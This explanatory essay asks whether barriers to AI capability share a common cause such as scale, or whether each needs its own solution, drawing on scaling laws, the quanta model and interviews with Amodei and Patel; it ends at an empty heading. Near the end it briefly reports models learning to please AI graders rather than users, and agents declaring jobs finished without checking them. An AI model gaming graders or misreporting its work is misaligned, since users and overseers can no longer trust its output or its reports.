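# Whether barriers to AI capability share a common cause or can make up for one another

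## What a barrier is and how barriers can be related

A barrier is something AI systems cannot do well, which somebody takes to stand in the way of greater capability. Forecasts of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, usually meaning an AI system that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people do, often start from a list of barriers. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores two OpenAI models on ten abilities that psychologists test in people, then gives a typical list. It includes abstract reasoning, an intuitive grasp of physics, memory for places, hallucination (producing false statements as if they were remembered facts) and continual learning (continuing to gain lasting knowledge and skill from experience after training has ended).

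A list of barriers doesn't show how they are related. One development might remove several of them at once, or researchers might have to solve them one by one. A system that is strong in one capability might also manage without another. Two forecasters who agree on every barrier can still make predictions decades apart if they disagree about how the barriers are related.

### Building and using a language model

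Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In pretraining, the first phase of training, the network receives text and predicts the next token (a short word or a piece of one). A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more likely. Engineers repeat this over trillions of tokens. The network learns whatever helps it predict, including grammar and geography, without anyone programming that knowledge in.

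A model fresh from pretraining continues text, which makes it an erratic assistant. Reinforcement learning (RL) then has the model try tasks and adjusts it towards whatever earned a reward. The reward may come from people who rate the answers, or from an automatic check, such as whether the solution to a maths problem is correct. Training on checkable answers took off in 2024. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, a careers charity's survey of the evidence, reports that GPT-4 did only slightly better than guessing on a set of doctoral-level science questions in 2023. The next year OpenAI applied RL to a later model, GPT-4o, and the result, o1, got 70% of them right.

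Developers and users can also use computing power after training, called inference compute, to have a model write out longer reasoning or attempt the same problem many times. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, works through the simplest case, where each attempt succeeds independently with probability p. At least one of K attempts then succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K, so a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a 65% chance of solving it at least once in ten tries. The actual gain is usually smaller, because real attempts tend to share mistakes and a person or program still has to recognise the right answer.

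Most evidence about barriers comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. People tend to say that a barrier has fallen when scores on the relevant benchmark get near the maximum. This is a rough test because the answer can depend on the success rate required, as it does for long tasks. According to 80,000 Hours, the best models of September 2026 had a 50% success rate on software and machine-learning tasks that take a human expert more than 16 hours, but an 80% success rate only on tasks that take a few hours.

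### What ten times the compute buys

Scale is the amount of computing power ("compute"), data and model size that developers use in training. Its importance rests on a regularity that researchers call a scaling law. The quantity involved is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text: the average, over all tokens, of −ln(the probability the model gave to the token that came next). Lower is better. In its basic form the law is

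L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is compute, A and α are positive constants that researchers fit to the results of past training runs, and L∞ is a floor. The floor exists because text is never wholly predictable, however good the predictor. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) introduced the terms "irreducible loss" for the floor and "reducible loss" for the part above it. Only that second part shrinks with compute.

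For real numbers one can turn to Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, who refitted the law to 240 training runs from a 2022 study by Hoffmann and colleagues. Their version separates the number of parameters N from the number of training tokens D:

L = 1.8172 + 482.01 / N^0.3478 + 2085.43 / D^0.3658

Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a developer with a bigger budget has to split it between the two. Under the best split, which Zhao derives, both fractions shrink at the same rate, here as C^(−0.178). Ten times the compute therefore leaves 66% of the gap above the floor, and a thousand times leaves 29%. Halving the gap takes about 49 times the compute.

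Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on about 20 tokens per parameter. Under the formula, its loss is 1.97. With ten times the compute, a developer would build a model with about 3.3 times the parameters, train it on about 3.1 times the text, and reach a loss of 1.92. The typical probability given to the correct next token (a geometric average) would rise from 13.9% for Chinchilla to 14.6% for the larger model, against a ceiling of 16.2%.

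The formula covers only loss, so it doesn't show how a drop of 0.05, which looks small for ten times the compute, affects a model's reasoning or memory. 80,000 Hours reports that each tenfold increase in training compute has historically brought steady gains across many tasks, which is why people care about such small differences. Zhao adds that loss can fall smoothly while a benchmark score jumps, because the benchmark gives credit only past some threshold.

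Zhao treats the law as an empirical regularity that holds while the model design, data and training method stay comparable, and that can fail when, for instance, good data run out. The floor is uncertain too. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it at 1.69, but the refit raised it to 1.82, mainly because the original fitting software had stopped too early. A loss of 1.97 is 0.28 above the first floor and 0.16 above the second, so the two estimates differ greatly on how much further loss can fall. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), which gave the earliest language-model version of the law, expressed loss as a pure power of compute with no floor. Under that formula, ten times the compute cuts the entire loss by about 12%, compared with under 3% under the refit at Chinchilla's size.

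*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits a curve to the share of tasks a model passes as reinforcement learning continues. The curve levels off at a ceiling that can be below 100%, so more of the same training may not get the model to pass every task.

### Barriers and input bottlenecks

An input bottleneck is a shortage of something developers need to build AI, such as compute, data or researchers' time. Writers often call barriers "bottlenecks" too (Hendrycks and colleagues use the word for weak long-term memory), and the two are easy to confuse. A barrier is a limitation of a finished model, whereas an input bottleneck limits the industry that makes models, and can do so even while the models are improving on every test.

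Chip supply is the clearest case of a barrier that is separate from what a model can or cannot do. 80,000 Hours estimates that AI already takes around half of the world's most advanced chip production. Chip factories depend on lithography machines made by one Dutch company, ASML, whose maximum output might support only 20% more chips each year from 2029. If chips also improve by 30% a year, training compute would grow by about half each year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently.

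Barriers to capability and shortages of resources affect each other. If models overcome these barriers through scale, a shortage of chips slows progress on all of them. Progress on capability can also ease a shortage. Once models could solve problems with checkable answers, developers could train the next model on the solutions, which eased the shortage of good text.

### Four relations between two barriers

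Take a pupil who does badly in both reading and arithmetic.

A pupil's weaknesses in reading and arithmetic are independent if fixing one leaves the other unchanged. For example, she may have missed the term in which her class learned to read and, separately, never learned her times tables. The weaknesses have a common cause if one factor produces both. If she is short-sighted and cannot see the board, glasses improve her marks in both subjects. In the AI case, a common cause is one factor whose growth removes several barriers, and the usual candidate is scale.

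Whether two skills are substitutes or complements determines how much a weakness in one lowers the result while it lasts. If a school admits pupils on their total marks, reading and arithmetic are substitutes, because more arithmetic makes up for less reading. If the entrance paper consists entirely of word problems, they are complements, because a pupil has to read each question and also do the sum. Her weaker skill then limits her result, and extra drill in arithmetic gains her nothing while she cannot read.

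So two barriers can be related in two of these ways at once. The short-sighted pupil's weaknesses on a paper of word problems share a cause and are also complements. The claim that scale fixes everything and the claim that a system is only as good as its weakest part are therefore sometimes compatible.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe both substitutes and complements among AI abilities. Users make up for a model's inability to store new memories by giving it a very long text to work from, such as a whole codebase. But the paper also compares a mind to an engine, whose weakest component limits its power. The two claims are consistent if long inputs only partly make up for the missing memory, and the paper does say that they fail for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context.

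The same ability scores can give very different totals depending on how the abilities are assumed to combine. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, took the ten scores that Hendrycks and colleagues had given GPT-5, OpenAI's main model of 2025, and combined them in different ways. The ordinary average, which lets strengths fully offset weaknesses, gives 58%. The geometric mean, which penalises unevenness, gives 16%. If the weakest ability sets the limit, the total is zero, because GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories. The 16% should be treated with some caution, because a single zero makes any geometric mean zero. Fourati therefore replaced the zero with a tiny positive number, and a different tiny number would give a different result.

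Little is known about which assumption is right for real work. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) divides cognition into ten faculties and says that a system behind humans in any one of them cannot match the generality of human intelligence. It leaves the practical effects of such a weakness to future empirical work.

### Why falling together proves little

If both of the pupil's marks rise over the year, the cause could be glasses or two good tutors, one for each subject, and her parents can't tell which from the marks alone. AI progress is hard to explain for the same reason. Many abilities have improved together while scale grew enormously, as one would expect if scale were their common cause. But money and the number of researchers also grew, and both were directed at each weakness separately, which could also explain the improvements.

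Dwarkesh Patel makes this point in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He quotes the researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars that developers pay doctors, scientists and other experts to write questions and worked answers aimed at exactly the abilities that benchmarks measure. 80,000 Hours gives another reason for caution, though it is much more optimistic about AGI. In its view, researchers notice when one source of progress is fading and look for the next, as they did when RL took over from pretraining as the faster route in 2024. A smooth upward trend may therefore consist of several separate fixes made one after another.

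Better evidence would be an ability that improves in a larger model even though the developers did not specifically train it. An ability that does not improve despite large increases in scale, but then improves with a new method, would be evidence for the opposite conclusion.

### Who holds what

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks scale removes most barriers. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, from early 2026, Amodei stands by a hypothesis from 2017 that clever special-purpose methods matter little compared with a short list of ingredients. His list is broader than scale in the usual sense because it also includes the variety of the data, the length of training and a training goal that keeps benefiting from more compute.

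Patel thinks that barriers need their own solutions and that more of them keep turning up. Understanding, learning from a few examples and reasoning each once looked like the last thing missing, but AGI did not follow when models acquired them. Amodei also thinks that one ability can make up for the lack of another. He told Patel that broad training together with long inputs may be enough without continual learning. His two views are compatible, because one is about what removes barriers and the other is about which barriers need to be removed.

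Forecasters need to know whether counting barriers makes sense. In an April 2025 interview with Patel, Besiroglu counted roughly one big new ability every three years, or one for every thousandfold increase in training compute. He thought compute could grow perhaps another thousandfold to ten-thousandfold before its cost became a sizeable share of world output. At that rate, the remaining increase would bring one more ability, and the date of AGI depends on how many are still missing. In the same conversation, Erdil estimated that AI would fully replace remote workers around 2045. But if scale removes barriers together, the number of barriers is of little use for forecasting, and the growth of compute is a better guide.

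## The view that scale removes most barriers

Amodei first wrote down his case for a common cause in 2017, in a document titled "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". Robotics and game-playing programs were then separate lines of work from language, and people treated reasoning as another separate problem. Amodei thought that the same short list of ingredients mattered in all of them, and in February 2026 he told Patel that he thought the list had seven items. Five of them are easy to state:

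1. Raw compute.
2. The quantity of data.
3. The quality and distribution of the data, which has to be broad.
4. How long training lasts.
5. An objective that can absorb almost any amount of compute. The objective is the quantity that training tries to improve. Predicting the next token is one that qualifies, and earning rewards for reaching a goal is another.

The other two concern normalisation and conditioning, techniques for keeping the numbers inside a network from growing or shrinking out of control during a large training run.

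None of the seven items on the list is an ability such as grammar, memory or reasoning. If Amodei is right, a developer who improves those items should make progress on all three abilities, and a researcher who devises a special method for one ability will mostly have wasted the effort.

Two years later Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made a similar case from the history of AI in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Most computer-chess researchers tried to program in what people understand about the game, but the machine that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on searching enormous numbers of moves. Go followed the same pattern twenty years later, though the winning programs also learned by playing against themselves. In a speech-recognition competition in the 1970s, programs with built-in knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract lost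 to statistical methods that did much more computing. In vision, programs that looked for edges and standard shapes gave way to neural networks.

Sutton's explanation is that computing gets exponentially cheaper, but its price looks fixed over the few years of a research project. The quickest way to improve a system in that time is to add human knowledge to it. The gains eventually stop, partly because the added knowledge makes the system too complicated to benefit from cheaper computing. General methods, by which Sutton means search and learning, keep improving as hardware improves.

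Sutton's essay is good evidence that building human knowledge into AI systems tends to lose in the long run, although he chose the four cases because they were prominent examples of the pattern. It is weaker evidence that today's methods need only more compute, because researchers had to invent self-play and convolution (a network design that applies the same pattern detector across a whole image) before anyone could scale them. Sutton also doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. Patel, who had interviewed him, raised this objection with Amodei, saying roughly that a system with the core of human learning wouldn't need developers to build practice environments to teach it Excel, PowerPoint and web browsing. So someone can accept Sutton's history and still think that a general method is missing.

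### How predicting text could teach many abilities

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the essayist Gwern Branwen explained why one factor might remove so many different barriers. The essay responded to GPT-3, which OpenAI announced that May. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, 117 times as many as its predecessor, GPT-2, and OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token. Yet after a few examples in its prompt, it could translate, do sums or unscramble anagrams. Nobody had designed it to pick up tasks from examples, an ability Gwern calls meta-learning.

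People write down sums, arguments, recipes and quarrels, so predicting all of that text requires some knowledge of arithmetic, logic, cooking and people. Gwern traces the order in which a model would learn these things as its loss falls, measured in bits per character, which is like the loss per token but with logarithms to base 2. A model that guesses at random needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how often each letter and the space occur brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Learning which words tend to appear together brings it to just under 3, and at about 2 the sentences begin to make sense. People who guess the next character of English text reach about 0.7.

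Later reductions in loss look tiny because they come from rare events. For example, in a sentence where Janelle eats ice cream because "she" likes sweet things, a model that hasn't learned how names go with pronouns has to guess between "he" and "she", which adds one bit of loss. Averaged over a sentence of about 70 characters, that is 0.014 bits per character. Gwern estimates that subtler errors, such as a character who is alive and then dead ten sentences later for no reason, add less than a ten-thousandth of a bit. If this is right, a seemingly negligible fall in loss can accompany a large change in what a model can do.

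That explains why a perfect predictor would need many abilities, but a real network could still do fairly well by using shortcuts. Gwern's answer is that shortcuts become less efficient as the data grows. A network can probably store tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general procedure for addition would need, and it learns the stored answers faster, so training on a small dataset favours memorising. But there are 81 million possible sums of two four-digit numbers alone, and the memorised table has to grow with every new one, whereas the procedure stays the same size. With enough varied examples, the procedure can reach a low loss using less of the network's capacity, and training moves the network towards it, perhaps quite suddenly.

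The same reasoning applies to whole tasks. A network trained on a handful of tasks can learn each one separately. When it is trained on thousands of slightly different tasks, a general method for inferring the task from the surrounding text takes fewer resources than thousands of separate solutions. Gwern thinks this is how GPT-3 acquired meta-learning, and that GPT-2 was either too small to do so or trained on too little data.

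Video games provide a small example of the effect. Researchers trained game-playing programs on different numbers of levels. With hundreds of levels, the programs learned those particular levels and got worse at others. With thousands, they began to cope with levels they had never seen. The result supports the part of the argument about variety, because only the number of levels changed.

Gwern listed several ways in which the argument could fail. Learning logic from prediction might take more text than exists, or networks too large to build. The network design might be incapable of abstraction and stop improving. Or a model might keep absorbing facts without learning to reason. Gwern thought GPT-3 had largely answered these worries, but also admitted that nobody had predicted quantitatively what GPT-3 could do or could say what a larger model would learn. The mechanism is therefore a reason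 to expect barriers to fall with scale, but not a way to predict when any particular one will fall.

### How many sudden gains make one smooth curve

Besides thresholds in benchmarks, there may be another reason why abilities appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) offered a mathematical explanation that also shows how a single cause could remove many unrelated barriers. They suppose that prediction depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta, each of which a model either has or lacks. Some quanta help with far more tokens than others, and models learn them in order of how often they are useful. The paper also assumes that this frequency follows a power law, so that the k-th most used quantum comes up in proportion to 1/k^(α+1) for some positive α.

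Here is a small case with α = 1. Suppose that every token calls for exactly one skill, and that 0.61/k² of all tokens call for skill number k. The most used skill then covers 61% of tokens, the next one 15%, and the hundredth only 0.006%. Let the loss on a token be 5 if the model lacks the skill and 1 if it has it. A model with the first n skills has an average loss of 1 plus 4 times the share of tokens whose skill is still missing. Suppose also that each skill takes up 1,000 parameters and that a model has to meet 100 examples of a skill to learn it. Then:

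| Skills learned | Average loss | Parameters needed | Training tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.23 | 10,000 | 16,000 |
| 100 | 1.024 | 100,000 | 1.6 million |
| 1,000 | 1.0024 | 1 million | 164 million |

Each tenfold increase in the number of skills, n, cuts the gap between the loss and its floor of 1 by a factor of ten, which is a scaling law. In general, the gap shrinks as n^(−α). Learning the fiftieth skill lowers the average loss by only 0.001, too little to notice on a graph, but the score on a benchmark that tests only that skill jumps from failure to success. On this picture, a forecaster who watches the benchmarks sees barriers fall one after another, each apparently for its own reason, although the developer has only trained larger models on more text.

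The example also shows that barriers with a common cause needn't disappear at the same time. The barriers to the tenth skill and the thousandth have the same cause, but the thousandth needs 100 times the parameters and 10,000 times the text. The order in which models learn skills depends on how often each skill helps to predict the training data, which may have little to do with how much people want it. Michaud and colleagues suggest that forecasters could predict when a capability will arrive by estimating that frequency. An ability that hardly ever helps to predict text would come very late, if at all.

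To test the idea, they built an artificial task from 500 puzzles. Each puzzle is to determine whether the sum of three particular bits in a 100-bit string is odd or even. The puzzles' frequencies followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. Small neural networks learned each puzzle abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, and the average loss over all 500 fell smoothly along a power law. This shows that the mechanism can work when the data have the right structure.

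It is less certain that ordinary language has that structure. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of a family of public language models called Pythia, and a power law with α = 0.083 fitted well for six of the seven sizes. If the quanta model is right, skills in real text are spread much more thinly than in the example above, and the thousandth most used skill would come up about 1/1,800 as often as the first. Michaud and colleagues also grouped 10,000 tokens by how the smallest Pythia model predicted them, and found many recognisable skills, such as continuing a sequence of numbers. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24, against a predicted −1.08. The uncertainty was at least 0.2, so the result is compatible with the theory but also with many others. On most individual tokens, the loss improved gradually over several model sizes. The quanta model can explain this if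 many skills contribute to one token, but a theory with no separate skills can explain it too. They call the assumption that everything a model learns is discrete "probably our riskiest".

The quanta model's treatment of data also looks too simple. It implies that if the loss falls with parameters at exponent α, it falls with training data at exponent α/(α+1), which is always smaller. The refitted Chinchilla formula has exponents of 0.348 for parameters and 0.366 for tokens, whereas the quanta model would predict 0.258 for tokens. One likely reason, which Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, is that larger networks learn more from the same data, while their model treats size and data as separate limits.

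They also treat the skills as independent, but experiments on real models suggest otherwise. In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to the first trillion tokens of training, and tested saved copies on 91 small tasks. There were 53 simple tasks, such as turning "run" into "running", and 38 that chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING". The models mostly learned the chained tasks after their parts. They also learned the tasks in a similar order, with copying first, then simple operations on words, then logic, and multi-step arithmetic towards the end. The rank correlation between two models' orders (1 would mean the same order) averaged 0.81 and was never below 0.64.

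This is some of the best evidence for a common cause in pretraining. The models came from four families, with different mixtures of text and code, and it seems unlikely that each team separately worked on verb endings and capital letters in the same order. However, the tasks were simple enough for small models, and the order agreed across models when Liu and colleagues used a fixed pass mark but not when they measured each model against its own best score. Scores on chained tasks that involved spelling a word backwards mostly stayed at zero throughout.

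If an ability requires several skills, a model can steadily improve at those skills while its performance on the combined ability stays at zero. This may look like a fundamental limitation until the model learns the last skill. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) describes several rival accounts of the order in which models learn. In one, broad training supplies the prerequisites for a narrow skill, so developers who trained only for that skill would progress more slowly than those who trained on everything.

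### Does reinforcement learning scale in the same way?

Pretraining is no longer the only phase that matters, so the view now depends on whether RL scales like pretraining. Amodei told Patel that it does. Other companies had published results showing that each tenfold increase in training time adds about the same number of points to scores on maths competitions. Amodei said that Anthropic saw the same pattern across a wide variety of RL tasks.

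Patel had pointed out that there was no public scaling law for RL like the one for pretraining, and Amodei gave no figures. The logarithmic rise cannot continue indefinitely on a test that stops at 100%, and *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* had found curves that level off, sometimes below a full score. A model that improves at competition maths by practising competition maths also doesn't show that RL is a common cause, because that would require practice at some tasks to improve performance on others.

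Amodei argues by analogy with two early language models that reinforcement learning (RL) will generalise as it is applied to a wider range of tasks. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on literary text, and getting better at that text did little to improve the model's predictions of other kinds. It trained GPT-2 on a broader range of text, collected from web pages that people had linked to on Reddit, and the model began to generalise. Amodei remembers giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, in effect doing a crude regression that nobody had taught it. He thinks RL is now making the same transition, having begun with maths competitions and moved on to code and then to many other tasks.

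The analogy is suggestive, but GPT-2 was also much larger than GPT-1, so the comparison can't separate the effect of broader data from that of size. Amodei also said that Anthropic already saw substantial generalisation from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them. He is better placed than most people to know, but he runs Anthropic, and its value depends on the claim being true.

Patel asked why companies spend so much effort teaching models to use particular programs such as Slack if models generalise. Amodei replied that he could speak only for Anthropic, which does this for the same reason it collects a wide range of documents for pretraining. He said that no single environment matters much, and that the variety is supposed to produce abilities that none of them teaches.

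Amodei applied the idea most boldly to robotics. Patel suggested that robots would need the human ability to learn on the job. Amodei thought that was one route, but that training on many video games, simulated robots and computer screens might also generalise to controlling a real robot. On that view, the same kind of training could remove two barriers that look quite different, operating a computer and operating a mechanical arm.

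Later in the interview Patel asked why more missing pieces of intelligence shouldn't keep turning up. Amodei answered with the history of supposed barriers that ended up "dissolving within the big blob of compute". Critics had doubted that models could keep track of nouns and verbs, then that they could grasp meaning as well as syntax, and then that they could reason, and models went on to do well at code and maths. He said that some barriers are real, such as the need for data, and allowed that continual learning might be another. His examples show that confident claims about what models can't do have a poor record, but not which of his seven factors removed each barrier. Models got better at reasoning at least partly because their training objective changed from predicting text to earning rewards for correct answers.

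### Compute alone, or everything on the list

Whether any barrier could count as evidence against the view depends on what "scale" covers. In the narrow reading, it means only compute, and barriers fall when developers add computing power without changing the data, objective or network design. If that were true, no important ability would stay flat through a very large increase in compute, and removing a barrier would never require a change of data or objective.

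The narrow reading is too strong. In the worked example, a model with 100,000 parameters has room for 100 skills, but if it has only 100,000 tokens to learn from, it acquires 24. Using extra compute to repeat those tokens wouldn't help, because the rarer skills are missing from them. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the quanta model in this way, with the number of skills limited jointly by model size and the amount of distinct text. This argument is theoretical, but Amodei's own history is consistent with it, since he credits GPT-2's generalisation to broader data. OpenAI also produced o1 by training an existing model towards a new objective.

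None of the view's main advocates relies on compute alone. Gwern's mechanism requires enough varied data that networks can't easily rely on shortcuts, and Sutton is writing about which methods can make use of compute. Gwern's "strong scaling hypothesis" also requires researchers to first find a network design that scales. Under this hypothesis, larger networks of that design will then develop more sophisticated behaviour without further invention. Under the "weak" hypothesis, which Gwern attributed to DeepMind in 2020, researchers still have to invent the parts of a mind one by one, and each part then improves with scale. Someone who holds the weak version can accept every scaling law and still expect many separate problems.

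In the broad reading, "scale" means all seven of Amodei's factors, which makes counterexamples hard to find. Suppose that models are bad at spreadsheets until a developer pays accountants to write ten thousand spreadsheet exercises and trains a model on them. Better data and a suitable objective are both on the list, so this counts as a success for the broad reading. But someone who believes that each barrier needs its own solution would say that the exercises were the solution, so the two sides disagree only about what to call the same events.

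Some results would still be evidence against the broad reading. One would be a barrier that remains after large improvements in all seven factors and can be removed only by changing the network's design or the way it learns. Continual learning could be such a barrier. Another would be a system with a lot of hand-built knowledge staying ahead of general methods for many years after both have cheap compute, since in Sutton's account of AI history such leads don't last.

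A developer could also test the broad reading directly by training models on 10, 100 and 1,000 kinds of task, with the same total compute for each, and measuring each model on kinds left out of training. If scores on the untrained tasks rise with the variety of the training, the factors on Amodei's list work as a common cause, as the number of levels did in the video games. If only the trained tasks improve, the models have learned many separate solutions, and calling them all "scale" would hide how much work each new ability takes.

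Amodei himself described a partial failure of this kind. In February 2026 he gave about a 90% chance that AI would reach the level of "a country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He attributed about half of the remaining doubt to events such as a war over Taiwan, and half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. If he turns out to be wrong, models master everything with a checkable answer, and much but not all of that skill carries over to other work.

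## The view that each barrier needs its own solution

Critics of scaling mostly accept that a larger model predicts text better, but they doubt that whatever removed the last barrier will also remove the next one. They often cite o1 as an example. In *AI is Racing Forward*, written for Second Thoughts in late 2024, shortly before o1's full release, Steve Newman pointed out that the ability to sustain a long chain of reasoning "didn't fall out of increased scale". The training method behind o1 had long been rumoured under the code names Q* and Strawberry. Newman thought AGI might need more breakthroughs of this kind.

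Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, had been making a broader version of the argument since 2022. He wanted hybrids of neural networks and symbolic AI, the older approach in which people program the rules of reasoning. According to Infobae's *“La gran mentira” de la IA* (2026), Marcus said in a November interview that AI companies have been building such hybrids since late 2023 and that nobody wants to admit it. Infobae also cites Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, whose code the company published by accident in March 2026. The code runs to more than 500,000 lines, and researchers in Abu Dhabi and London estimated that 98.4% of it is a harness, the ordinary software around a simple loop in which the model outputs a request and the program carries it out.

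Counting lines of code is a poor way to tell where an ability comes from. A harness handles permissions, tools and memory, which nearly every task needs, so one harness can serve many kinds of work. An Infobae columnist who builds such systems for companies recalls that until 2025 developers wrote rules for each case, because a model working alone for ten steps strayed from the task. Now the model supplies the expert knowledge. Some failures, such as declaring a job finished without checking it, called for rules outside the model, but developers seem to write fewer solutions for particular barriers than they used to.

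A controlled comparison is better evidence for the critics. Marcus's *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes a Tufts University experiment with the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack must be moved piece by piece under fixed rules. A hybrid with a symbolic planner solved the three-block version 95% of the time, while the better of two robot-control models without a planner solved it 34% of the time. The hybrid also solved a four-block version it had never seen 78% of the time, which neither of the other models could complete, and it used nearly a hundred times less energy. However, a puzzle with exact rules is ideal for a planner, so the result is weak evidence about tasks without such rules.

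The most persuasive reply is that new methods need scale. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argues in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* that better pretraining "makes all the other steps much easier", because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes as it tries out ideas and learns from them. If he is right, scale and method are complements, and o1's training would have achieved much less on a far smaller model. Brockman gave no figures, but a developer could test the claim by applying the same reinforcement learning to models of several sizes and seeing whether the gain grows with size.

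### Practice environments and the general learner

Patel made a different argument, based on what AI companies buy. His December 2025 essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast described a supply chain of firms that make RL environments, simulated workplaces where a model practises tasks such as building a financial model in Excel. He argued that people don't rehearse every piece of software they might need. So either models will soon learn on the job by themselves, which makes the practice pointless, or they won't, which means AGI isn't close.

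Patel describes a dinner at which a biologist said her recent work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and that developers could easily train a model for it. Patel thought this missed the point, because another laboratory prepares its slides differently, and building a new training pipeline for each small task of that kind would not be worthwhile. A person can learn the task from explanations and experience. Patel thinks jobs are full of such tasks, which change from day to day.

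Some people had told Patel that this clumsy training is worthwhile if it produces an automated AI researcher, which can then invent a better way of learning. He found it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that people have failed to solve for most of a century. He also noted that a company with that plan wouldn't need to teach its models to make slides. A second objection is that it costs less to teach a skill once, during training, than again for every customer. Patel agreed that this is true of using browsers and terminals, but not of knowledge specific to one company.

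Patel's dilemma leaves out the possibility Amodei raised, that varied practice produces general skill. Practice on Excel might then make a model better at programs it has never seen. Also, a company that can earn money next year from a model that is good with spreadsheets will pay for spreadsheet practice even if it expects a general learner two years later. Its purchases are therefore much stronger evidence about the next model or two than about 2030.

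The number of environments that developers need for each new program would be more informative, but only the companies can know it. That number should fall as the collection grows if variety produces general skill, and stay about the same if every skill is separate.

### Work that is hard to check

Reinforcement learning needs a reward for every attempt, which may be why AI has advanced so unevenly. Suppose training on some task takes a million attempts. A program can check a million answers to maths problems overnight, but an expert who takes ten minutes to judge a business plan would need more than 80 working years to judge a million. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding researchers, says in The Decoder's *LLMs crush coding and math but choke on casual questions* that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to automate.

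Newman pointed out that people also build benchmarks from the tasks that are easy to check. Developers therefore train models on the same kind of work they use to score them, which makes progress look more general than it is.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. The Experimental History essay *Infinite midwit* goes further. It argues that the intelligence people can train and test has nothing to do with the kind that vague problems need, and that the hole in AI's abilities is as big as it was in 2022.

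Recent tests also found this gap, but suggest that it can narrow. Ten days after Kapoor and colleagues published their essay, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented new results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. When METR had models design new tests of AI, its researchers found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated some of the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

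OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete its own research tasks alone. For tasks of two to four hours, the share rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%. So models do about as well on two-to-four-hour research tasks as on the benchmark tasks of more than 16 hours that 80,000 Hours described. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that this gap is widening, because the length of real tasks that OpenAI's agents can do with 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than benchmark trends predict. But these benchmark trends are uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that METR's estimate of 12 hours for one model, Claude Opus 4.6, had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours.

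How easily results can be checked doesn't fully explain why AI agents do better at some tasks than others. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but only 25% of tasks in writing the code that runs finished models for users. Engineers can test that code by running it, so something else must also matter, perhaps how much surrounding software an agent has to understand.

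OpenAI's figures give some support to Amodei's claim, which he makes with some doubt, that skill carries over from checkable tasks to others. Success on real research tasks doubled in seven months, though the company may have trained its agents directly on such work. METR's report on Anthropic also gives the claim some support. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did from March 2024 to October 2025, probably mostly because AI is helping with the research. METR's range was 1.3 to 3 times, and it saw no clear bottleneck. Models' weak judgment hasn't prevented this speed-up, perhaps because people still supply the judgment.

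Developers could also try to make more kinds of work checkable, for example by having one model grade another. In summer 2025, The Decoder reported rumours of a "universal verifier" at OpenAI, but OpenAI had released nothing of the kind by spring 2026. Models can also learn to get high grades without doing what the user wanted. Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at whatever an AI grader will rate highly, which might not match what the user wanted.

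### Limits claimed to hold at any size

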